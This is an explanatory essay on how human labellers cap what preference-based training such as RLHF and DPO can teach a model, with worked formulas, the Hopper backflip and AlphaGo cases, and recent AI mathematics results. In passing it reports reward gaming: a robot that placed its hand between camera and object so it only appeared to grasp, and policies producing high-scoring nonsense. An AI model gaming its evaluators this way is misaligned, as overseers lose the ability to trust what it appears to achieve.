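# The limit that human labellers place on preference-based training

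## What does a human labeller contribute to preference-based training?

Preference-based training improves an AI model by asking people, called labellers, which of its answers is better and rewarding the model for producing more answers like the ones they choose. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Some labellers are paid for this work, and others are ordinary users of a product who are asked for their opinion. Labellers also limit what the method can achieve. If they cannot recognise a good way of solving a problem, their choices cannot reward it and may train the model out of it.

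Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that relying on human "prejudgement" usually puts a ceiling on a model's performance. Prejudgement is their word for the standard arrangement, in which an expert decides whether the model's proposal is good, or picks the best of several, before anyone has seen the consequences. In their view, the model then cannot discover better strategies "that are underappreciated by the human rater". They base this on how the training works and report no measurement of the ceiling.

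Hanada (2026) gives a milder version of Silver and Sutton's claim in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of lecture notes for undergraduates. Hanada warns that labellers who cannot fully understand a model's answers might rate them very poorly even when they are correct or insightful, and that labellers can also rate a wrong answer highly because it looks convincing. Hanada writes "might" where Silver and Sutton write "cannot", and the size of that difference depends on how training uses labellers' judgements.

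### One prompt through the pipeline

Take an everyday request: "I have a Spanish vocabulary test on Friday. How should I study?"

A freshly pretrained language model continues text, and might respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore tune it on examples of instructions and good responses before starting RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives about 10,000 such examples as the typical scale for the recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

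The developers sample two answers from the model. Answer A suggests rereading the word list every evening and lays out a neat timetable. Answer B suggests covering the list, testing yourself, and going back over the words you missed, and warns that this will feel slow and discouraging. Suppose the student would know more words on Friday by following B.

A labeller reads answers A and B and chooses A. That choice is all the labeller contributes. Some projects also record how strongly the labeller prefers one answer (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but as Lambert notes, they still reduce this to a plain choice before training the reward model. The reason for the choice is lost too, so a labeller who chooses A because they think rereading works produces the same record as one who chooses it because they like the timetable. The record means only that this labeller preferred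 A to B, not that A is a good answer.

Developers often ask several people about the same pair and combine the votes. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, treats this as a separate step and points out that majority voting on factual questions has a defence that goes back to Condorcet: if voters judge independently and each is right more often than wrong, the majority is right even more often. But the majority is wrong more often than each labeller if a shared blind spot (a systematic error, such as marking down a strategy because it is unfamiliar) makes each one wrong more often than right. If each of five labellers independently has a 30% chance of picking the worse study plan, the majority picks it about 16% of the time. If that chance rises to 70% because self-testing sounds unpleasant to most people, the majority picks the worse plan about 84% of the time, and hiring more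 labellers would raise that figure further.

The choices then go into a reward model, which is usually another copy of the language model, trained to give any answer a score. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, $A \succ B$ means that a labeller prefers $A$, and $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. If 80 labellers out of 100 prefer the rereading plan,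 the best-fitting lead is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39.

Only the difference between scores matters, so labellers don't have to agree on an absolute scale, which Hanada gives as one reason for asking for comparisons. But it also means that the score is an estimate of how often people would choose an answer, and the formula doesn't include Friday's test. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert lists what this single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, and the labeller's own psychology and culture.

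The last step trains the policy, which is the model itself seen as a probability distribution over answers. The algorithm samples fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. No labeller reads these answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts and then ran this stage on 31,000. The objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

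The policy is $\pi$, and $y$ is an answer it produces. The outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts, and the inner one averages over answers. The starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

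The study plans show how the reward and the divergence penalty trade off. Suppose the starting model produces plans A and B equally often, and the reward model scores A, the rereading plan, higher by 1.39. Producing A 90% of the time raises the average reward by about 0.55 and creates a divergence of about 0.37. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence, so the change is well worth making when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the penalty is less than 0.04, but not when $\beta$ is 2 and the penalty is 0.74.

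Developers include the penalty because a reward model assigns a score to any text, and a policy trained only to raise that score can end up producing nonsense that happens to rate highly. The penalty also slows the disappearance of the self-testing advice, but only because it keeps the policy close to the starting model's behavior, including its bad habits.

A popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), has the same objective and gives the labeller the same role, but it omits the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected answers.

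### Demonstrations, comparisons and outcome reports

Comparisons are one kind of data that a person can give a model, and demonstrations are another. In a demonstration, the person writes an answer and the model learns to imitate it, so a teacher who has never heard of self-testing will not include it in a study plan they write. Labellers who compare answers only have to pick the better one. Lambert says it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write the good one, so a labeller may well reward a study plan that they would never have come up with.

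An outcome report comes later, after the student has followed the plan and taken the test. The student writes back that 18 out of 20 words were right. The student doesn't need an opinion about self-testing to report this.

Silver and Sutton say explicitly that a person can be the source of such a report. One of their examples contrasts a user who says whether a cake was tasty with an expert who judges the recipe before anyone bakes it. In another, a language-learning assistant's reward comes from exam results. The ceiling they describe therefore depends on when the judgement happens. Someone who judges recipes poorly can still report accurately whether a cake was tasty, which is why Silver and Sutton want signals based on outcomes to replace prejudgement.

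It can be hard to tell from the data whether someone rated an answer before trying it or after seeing the outcome. Many products show a thumbs-up button under each answer. A student might press it on Monday because the timetable looks tidy, or on Saturday to report that the plan worked, and the stored record may look identical in both cases.

Coyne separates three roles that a labeller's choice can play. A labeller may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to look at, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a share of authority over how the system behaves, as a representative of the public. The ceiling is easiest to understand when the choice is evidence. For example, there is a correct answer to which study plan leaves more words in memory, and labellers can get it wrong. When labellers extend the designers' judgement, doing the job well means reproducing the designers'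 blind spots, so the designers' understanding sets the ceiling.

The claim is much weaker when the labeller contributes authority. In a lecture, Lambert asks which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better, and describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. It is hard to say what better strategy a reader has missed by liking the other poem more. Most real requests mix the two sorts of question. The student wants a plan that works and a friendly tone, and the labeller has to judge both with one click.

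For some tasks, nobody needs to judge or report anything because a program can check the result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Lambert and colleagues named in autumn 2024 for their Tülu 3 model, trains the policy in the same way but replaces the reward model with a program. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or run a piece of code against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RLVR, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time at almost no cost, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. The guide concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way. For example, a program cannot score the study advice on the day the model gives it, though it can mark the vocabulary test.

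### How much frontier training still uses human preferences

Human labellers contribute a smaller share of the training than they once did, though nobody outside the companies can quantify it. Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. InstructGPT's 2022 recipe used human demonstrations, then human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against the resulting reward model. By January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) had become the main driver. Several of the 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and merge them into one.

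Developers still use learned preferences alongside checkable rewards. R1's final stage combined the two. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides its reinforcement learning in the same way, using verifiers for tasks with checkable answers and a reward model trained on curated pairs of preferred and rejected answers for the rest.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) contains the most direct statement from a leading company. It reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, the vast majority of its alignment training was standard chat-based RLHF data. Alignment training is aimed at how the model behaves, so this share excludes whatever taught the model mathematics or programming. It is also unclear how many of the choices in that data came from people, since Anthropic pioneered the use of AI models to make such comparisons. The company has since added documents about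 the principles it wants Claude to follow, fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and a wider range of training situations. Less information is public about its newest models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 as having had "substantial post-training" and gives no share for human preferences.

Other evidence is indirect. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, but reports that companies across the industry regard human data as a major technical advantage. A contract of around half a million dollars for this data is considered small. According to *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course, AI-written text has largely replaced human writing for demonstrations, but the evidence for preferences is mixed. Academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably to human ones, while the leading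 companies still guard their human labels.

Smaller teams often do without labellers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used no new human judgements in its RLHF stage and took all of its rewards from a reward model that another group had released. Whatever human preferences shaped that reward model therefore also influenced Rufus-Air's training.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. This only compares the two sources, so it does not show that human bias is small enough to ignore. If labellers share a failure to appreciate good strategies, for example, that is a bias. Replacing the labeller with an AI judge may raise or lower the limit on training. The AI's judgement is still what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement, because it also rates a response, such as a study plan, before the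 results are known.

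## Must a labeller be able to think of a strategy in order to reward it?

When a model learns from demonstrations, Silver and Sutton's ceiling means roughly that it can never have a better idea than its labellers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open language models, puts the cap at the writing ability of the most skilled labellers. The model may well fall short of that, because it also imitates the careless demonstrations.

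Like Lambert, *Llama 2* argues that people can compare answers they could not have written, much as someone who can't paint can criticize a painting. The paper adds that a model trained on these comparisons may write things that even the best annotators would not have thought of. Many of Meta's team preferred demonstrations at the start of the project, but the paper concludes that demonstrations may no longer be the gold standard.

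Meta's team argued that labellers can reward answers they could not have written themselves, but did not test this. Their chart of successive versions shows the worst answers disappearing, which could happen even if the model never wrote anything better than its best annotator could. They go further and credit RLHF with language models' superior writing, but only as a hypothesis ("we posit").

### Teaching a backflip with 900 comparisons

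Better evidence came from robotics several years earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for tasks where people can recognize the behavior they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. One task was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, do backflips. A person's body is nothing like Hopper's, and steering the robot's joints by hand through a backflip would be very hard.

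The Hopper robot began by moving at random. The program showed a labeller two clips of its movements, each one to two seconds long, and the labeller picked the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A reward model then learned from these choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, where a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments. The labeller never says which moment made a clip better, but over many comparisons the reward model can learn which moments tend to appear in the winning clips. Meanwhile, the robot practised against this reward model, and the labeller compared new clips of its attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot also got about 70 hours of simulated practice in the background.

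So the strong claim is false for comparisons, because the labellers rewarded a sequence of joint movements that they could not have worked out themselves. But the result has limits.

A backflip can be demonstrated, and it can also be specified, though with difficulty. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) taught a simulated agent to backflip with one video and 350 human annotations. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and that the formula also produced backflips, but less elegant ones. The labels for Hopper came from the researchers themselves, who knew how the method worked, whereas contractors labelled most of the standard tasks in the same paper.

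More importantly, the labellers already knew what a backflip was, even though they didn't know how to produce one. Suppose instead that the task had been to reward good ways of moving around, and that the labellers had never seen or imagined a somersault. They might have marked down every clip in which the robot tipped over backwards. That case is much closer to what worries Silver and Sutton.

The reward model must also be able to represent what the labeller recognized. *Preference Transformer* (2023) taught Hopper to do two backflips in one jump with 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it could not count the rotations, which the labeller could do easily.

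### What has to go right

For a comparison to reward a strategy that the labeller would never have thought of, four things have to go right:

1. The model has to produce the strategy in an answer that a labeller sees.
2. The labeller has to see the part that makes the answer better.
3. The labeller has to understand why the strategy works, unless they can see that it worked.
4. The labeller has to believe that the model can carry the strategy through.

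A labeller may also choose the better strategy by luck or because they like the layout, but they will choose a worse strategy this way just as often.

Sampling limits which strategies labellers can reward. Suppose a model uses a particular strategy in one answer out of 10,000. A collection of 33,000 pairs contains 66,000 answers, so the strategy will appear about six or seven times. Even if the labellers choose it every time, the reward model has only those few examples to learn from. If the strategy first appears while the policy is training against the reward model, no labeller sees it, and its score depends on how much it resembles answers that labellers did compare.

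Labellers can make up for some of this by rewarding partial progress. In the Atari racing game Enduro, a standard algorithm that learned from the real game score did badly because its random moves rarely got it past another car. Christiano and colleagues found that human labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing, and that the agent trained on their preferences did better than the one trained on the score. The backflip presumably benefited in the same way, since a labeller can prefer the clip in which the robot leans backwards. But this only helps if the early steps look like improvements. If a strategy looks worse before it looks better, labellers may reject its early steps and keep the agent from learning it.

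Labellers can also miss what matters in a clip. In another Atari game, Q*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. The same method eventually came close to ordinary reinforcement learning when a program generated the labels from the true score, so the problem seems to have been the human labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Q*bert are confusing and hard to judge, although they ran the human version only once. People can also reward a failure when they can't see it clearly. OpenAI describes a robot that learned to put its hand between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

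Labellers can also miss things in long technical texts. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written paper about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that one step of the argument was a major result in its own right. That step shows that checking a list for duplicates takes a number of logic gates that grows faster than the list, and computer scientists had wanted a bound of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced the result, and according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Zamir finds the text long and hard to follow and says it is unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that the paper's abstract refers to the result, and that Zamir thinks it may matter more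 than the one in the title. A labeller comparing this paper with another could easily have chosen between them without noticing what may be the most important result in either.

Labellers need less understanding when success is visible. Anyone who watches Hopper land upright can reward it without knowing how the joints did it. A study plan, a business strategy or a line of argument usually has no visible result when it is labelled, so the labeller has to follow the reasoning, which can take far longer than labelling allows. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain systems of equations. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes how Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent several weeks doing almost nothing but working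 to understand the proof. She had help from other leading specialists, including Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, and from an AI model. The contractors who labelled clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds over an average comparison. These are extreme cases, and most labelling falls between them, but a labeller with ten minutes and no specialist training is much closer to the contractors.

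### Believing that the model can do it

A labeller may understand a strategy and still reject it because they doubt the model can carry it out. For example, a labeller comparing two plans from a coding agent might prefer a small patch to a redesign that would be better if the agent could finish it.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem using a car that can take either a short road along the edge of a cliff or a long road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but may kill a clumsy one. The right choice for a labeller therefore depends on how well the car will drive after training, which nobody knows yet.

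To test whether such beliefs affect people's choices, the researchers recruited 259 participants for a study with simulated driving videos. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips that all showed legal driving. In each pair, one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. After removing inattentive participants and equalizing the group sizes, the researchers had 46 people in each group.

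People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis kept only answers given with extremely high confidence, so the study is decent evidence that beliefs about a model can shift people's choices, but it doesn't measure how far ordinary labellers' beliefs distort preference data. It also tested attitudes to risk in a familiar activity, so applying the result to unfamiliar strategies requires a further inference.

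Dandekar and colleagues measured the effect of wrong beliefs in a much simpler setting, a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and some cliff squares. A formula generated the labels using an assumed rate of random moves by the agent. An agent that never moved at random scored 7.92 points on average when trained with the correct rate, but 1.71 when the assumed rate was 30%. Overestimating the agent also lowered its score. An agent that moved at random half the time scored −7.36 with the correct rate and −8.45 when the assumed rate was zero.

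In these results, underrating the flawless agent led to a loss of between 4.4 and 6.2 points, while overrating an agent never led to a loss of more than about 3.6. If models improve faster than labellers' impressions of them, underrating is also the more likely mistake. The grid is small, though, so it only weakly supports that conclusion.

They also prove a limit on the damage:

$$J \;\ge\; J^{*} - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

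$J$ is the expected total reward of the trained policy, and $J^{*}$ is what it would have been if the labeller had held the best possible beliefs. The labeller misjudges the value of one action in one situation by $\delta$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the next step counts compared with the current one. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point can leave $J$ up to 10 points below $J^{*}$, because the agent may keep returning to that situation. The proof assumes noiseless labels and a policy that learns each situation separately. It doesn't cover neural networks, where a mistake about one situation can spread to others.

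They advise showing labellers representative recordings of what the current model does before asking them to judge. Labellers who have seen the recordings will sometimes reject the bolder strategy, and they are right to do so when the model would carry it out badly.

### Move 37 and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known case of experts failing to recognize a good strategy is from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right-hand side of the board. Google Arts & Culture recounts that one commentator checked the screens in case there had been a mistake. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, said that AlphaGo's move was not a human move. AlphaGo won the game and the match, 4–1, and DeepMind calls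 the move pivotal.

If someone had asked these experts to compare move 37 with a more conventional move a minute after AlphaGo played it, some of them would probably have chosen the conventional one. But nobody asked them, and the evidence people usually cite doesn't measure how they would have rated the move. In a statement that History of Information reproduces, the AlphaGo team put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000, which is an estimate of how often people would think of the move and choose it. Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated odds, and Lee both thought of it and won with it. Fan Hui also called move 37 beautiful, so people can be astonished by a move and still appreciate it.

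AlphaGo could learn such moves without anyone approving them. It started from human games and then improved by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. But it still had to try such moves to learn them. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the program must have learned the value of move 37 during this self-play, and that a different training run might never have explored moves of that kind.

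In 2017 DeepMind removed the human games altogether. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began with random play. Over three days it played 4.9 million games against itself. For comparison, the team trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting human moves but beat the player trained on human games within the first 24 hours. After three days it won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

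After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero's first choice matched the professional's move in 49.0% of positions. The larger version matched it in 51.3%. These figures are too weak to support Leech's inference, in *A ceiling for human expertise*, that the best human players go wrong on at least half their moves. The network trained to imitate people matched the professionals only slightly more often on the same games, at 54.3%, and many positions have several moves that are about equally good. Leech also concedes that the argument wrongly treats a game as a set of independent moves. The match results are much stronger evidence that human play was missing something. Silver and colleagues also report that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer variations that had been unknown.

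AlphaGo Zero provides only indirect evidence about labellers. Its human-trained rival had learned by imitating amateurs' games, so the contest shows the limit on learning from demonstrations. Testing the limit on learning from comparisons would require a third player, trained on professionals' judgements of which of two moves was better, and the experiment didn't include one. Such a player might have become much stronger than the imitator, because professionals can often see that a move is good after somebody else has played it. It is much less clear whether it would have learned to play something like move 37.

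### Results that experts did not expect

Mathematics provided newer examples in 2026. The ordinary way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster method, and later work lowered the exponent to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers, and IFLScience reported that most experts expected it to reach 2 eventually. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes opinions on this question as based on a sense of how the world should be.

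The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that gets arbitrarily close to that exponent, and its paper of November 24 proved that no method can do better. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with 10,000 rows therefore takes about a billion steps, compared with 100 million if the exponent were 2. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity researcher Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value than by anyone being able to prove a limit above 2.

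The October release also included a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. Arnold Schönhage and Strassen conjectured in 1971 that n log n steps would be enough, and mathematicians widely believed that no method could use fewer. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi reports the view that this was probably the most shocking result in the release, since very few people would have predicted even a slight improvement.

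Nobody has tested whether experts labelling an AI's early attempts at these problems would have marked them down, but it is somewhat plausible. A mathematician who was sure that the exponent was 2 would have seen little point in a plan to prove that it was higher, and one with no opinion about the value might still have thought a proof hopeless. But mathematicians also know that conjectures can fail, and some of them like a bold attempt.

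It also matters whether the expert is judging a direction or a finished piece of work. The Conversation's *We've found a quicker way to multiply really big numbers* describes how Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the leading mathematicians of the 20th century, conjectured around 1956 that multiplying two n-digit numbers always takes at least about n² steps. He thought that if there were a shortcut, somebody would have found it in the thousands of years that people had been multiplying. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a method that takes fewer steps.

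Multiplying 23 by 41 with the method taught at school takes four small multiplications: 2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1. Karatsuba's method needs only three: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3, and the product of the digit sums, (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, which is the number of tens, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. The advantage grows with the length of the numbers, and for thousand-digit numbers Karatsuba's method needs about 17 times fewer multiplications.

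If Kolmogorov had been asked in 1959 to choose between a proposal to look for such a shortcut and one to prove that none existed, he might well have chosen the proof. Yet almost anyone who can multiply could check the finished method in a few minutes. Labellers are therefore likely to do the most harm when they judge an unfamiliar approach before it has produced anything. This problem mostly did not arise in OpenAI's October results, because the model usually worked from a single prompt, with no expert rating its ideas along the way.

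## What does a model learn when labellers undervalue a good strategy?

Labellers can reject a good strategy by accident or because they share a mistaken belief about it. Accidental rejections mostly slow training down, but a shared mistaken belief can teach the model to avoid the strategy, and collecting more labels makes that more likely.

The student with the vocabulary test can again either reread the list (F, the familiar plan) or self-test (N, the less familiar one). In this hypothetical case, 90% of students who follow N pass the test, compared with 60% of those who follow F, but labellers still choose F 70% of the time.

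### Errors that cancel out

If the labellers are only careless, each might have a 60% chance of choosing N. When 25 of them judge the pair independently, the majority then chooses N about 85% of the time, and with 101 labellers the figure is about 98%. If the labellers share a blind spot and each has only a 40% chance of choosing N, those figures fall to about 15% and 2%. Labellers can share a blind spot without talking to one another, for example, if they all learned at school to reread their notes.

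A reward model averages in a similar way, because it fits one score to many people's choices. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing some of the labels in a preference dataset with random ones. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher, the models scored 0.804 with a quarter of the labels randomized, 0.757 with half and 0.722 with three quarters. With only random labels, they scored 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Random labels favour neither answer, so the genuine labels still determine which one the model tends to score higher.

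Automatic checkers, which mark answers right or wrong, show a similar pattern. After reviewing 58 studies of them, Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are. If a checker accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones at random, then in theory the errors multiply the learning signal by

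$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

When the checker gets 40% of each kind wrong, $J$ is 0.2 and the model still learns, but more slowly. At 60%, $J$ is −0.2 and training makes the model worse. The turning point is one half, as it is for the 25 labellers.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate on one kind of comparison. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that label noise varies between examples, with people agreeing much more often when an answer plainly ignores the instructions than when the choice is a matter of judgement. A dataset's labels could be 75% correct overall but only 30% correct on the pairs that involve self-testing.

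### How a model can surpass its teachers

Averaging also explains how a model can do better than the people it learned from. Cunningham (2023) describes several ways this can happen in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. If people's answers contain independent noise, a model that learns the typical answer will beat most of them. People also tend to write about what they know, so a model can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. But if a model learns from one person's record of everything they have observed, and generalizes from it as that person does, it will give the same answers as that person, including the mistakes.

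In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the effect of noise by training chess models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only players below a chosen rating. They then lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely option. At temperatures near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. A weak player often finds reasonable moves and then blunders, and if different players blunder in different ways, the most common move is usually a decent one.

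The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because its training games were less varied, and they found that these players chose less varied moves in common positions. With more care, a player rated 1000 might play roughly like one rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 would need more than care to play like one rated 2000. Removing the noise from the players' moves doesn't supply skill that they all lack. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

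In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom was right about only 20% of a set of invented facts. The model got more than 80% of them right. This worked because the experts' mistakes were scattered over many wrong answers, so the correct answer was still the most common one. But a labeller comparing two study plans can make only one mistake, so all the labellers who are wrong choose the same plan. If only 20% of labellers choose N, averaging their choices will still favour the other plan. Abreu and colleagues also note that non-experts often share their misconceptions, in which case a model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it.

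Whether labellers share a blind spot depends partly on who they are. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals at a university, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, they argue that scores vary systematically with the distance between a proposal and the evaluator's expertise. Labellers with similar training would tend to share this kind of error, while in a more varied group some of the errors might cancel out.

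### What training makes of a 70% preference

When labellers choose F over N 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives N a score 0.847 lower than F's, since ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, so the measured preference for F will usually fall between 65% and 75%. Collecting 10,000 comparisons reduces the standard error to about 0.46 points, but this only gives developers a more precise estimate of how often people choose the worse plan.

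They can't find the mistake by studying the votes more closely, either. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that comparisons can reveal how labellers' biases differ from one another, but not the average bias they share. You would see the same 70% preference if N were 0.847 worse and nobody were biased, or if N were 0.5 better and every labeller marked it down by 1.347. Telling these cases apart takes information from outside the votes, such as the students' test results.

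The same paper shows how far training can amplify a shared bias. The researchers added signatures to existing answers, using first names associated with particular genders and races, and simulated 60 labellers who tended to favour some names. A labeller with the average bias would pick the favoured signature about 73% of the time when two answers were otherwise equal. Before training, the model used the favoured and unfavoured names equally often. After training with DPO, the variant that learns directly from the pairs, it used the favoured one with a probability of 0.96. This bias was artificial, but Ferrara and colleagues also found that training on real labellers' choices made answers longer, because those labellers favoured length.

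A 73% preference can become a 96% habit because training maximizes the reward instead of copying the labellers' proportions. The policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective is:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Training multiplies the old probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the starting model recommends N in 10% of its answers and F in the other 90%, so the odds of N are 1 to 9. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the labellers' reward multiplies those odds by $e^{-0.847/0.5}$, or about 0.18. The odds become 1 to 49, and N falls to 2% of answers.

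Now replace the labellers' reward with the true success rate, which is 0.9 for N and 0.6 for F. The same calculation multiplies the odds by $e^{0.3/0.5}$, or about 1.8, and N rises to about 17%. A smaller $\beta$, and so a weaker penalty, exaggerates both movements:

| $\beta$ | Share of N, labellers' reward | Share of N, true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.8% |
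| 0.1 | 0.002% | 69% |

Only the directions in the two columns are comparable, because a Bradley–Terry score and a pass rate use different scales. Measuring the pass rate out of 10 instead of 1 would have made the right-hand column far more extreme.

A milder bias could also hold N back. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked at 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, where "typical" means that a language model trained only to predict text would have been likelier to write it. The researchers describe the reward as the answer's true value plus $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the starting model. The best policy then becomes:

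$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is half of $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 1.5. Even if the two plans were equally good, N's odds would fall from 1:9 to 1:27, and its share would drop from 10% to 3.6%. With $\beta$ at 0.5, N's true reward would have to be about 0.55 higher than F's for N to stay at 10%.

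*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model measures typicality. Those figures use the average probability per token (a word or part of one), so a calculation about whole answers can't use them directly. The finding is also about text, not strategies. Labellers may prefer conventional wording because it is clearer, and a model can explain an unusual plan in ordinary prose. The finding is reasonable evidence that labellers favour the familiar, but it doesn't establish how often they reject a better idea.

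### How a strategy disappears

In theory, N never disappears completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that, with this kind of penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce. But if a strategy's probability is tiny, labellers may never see it.

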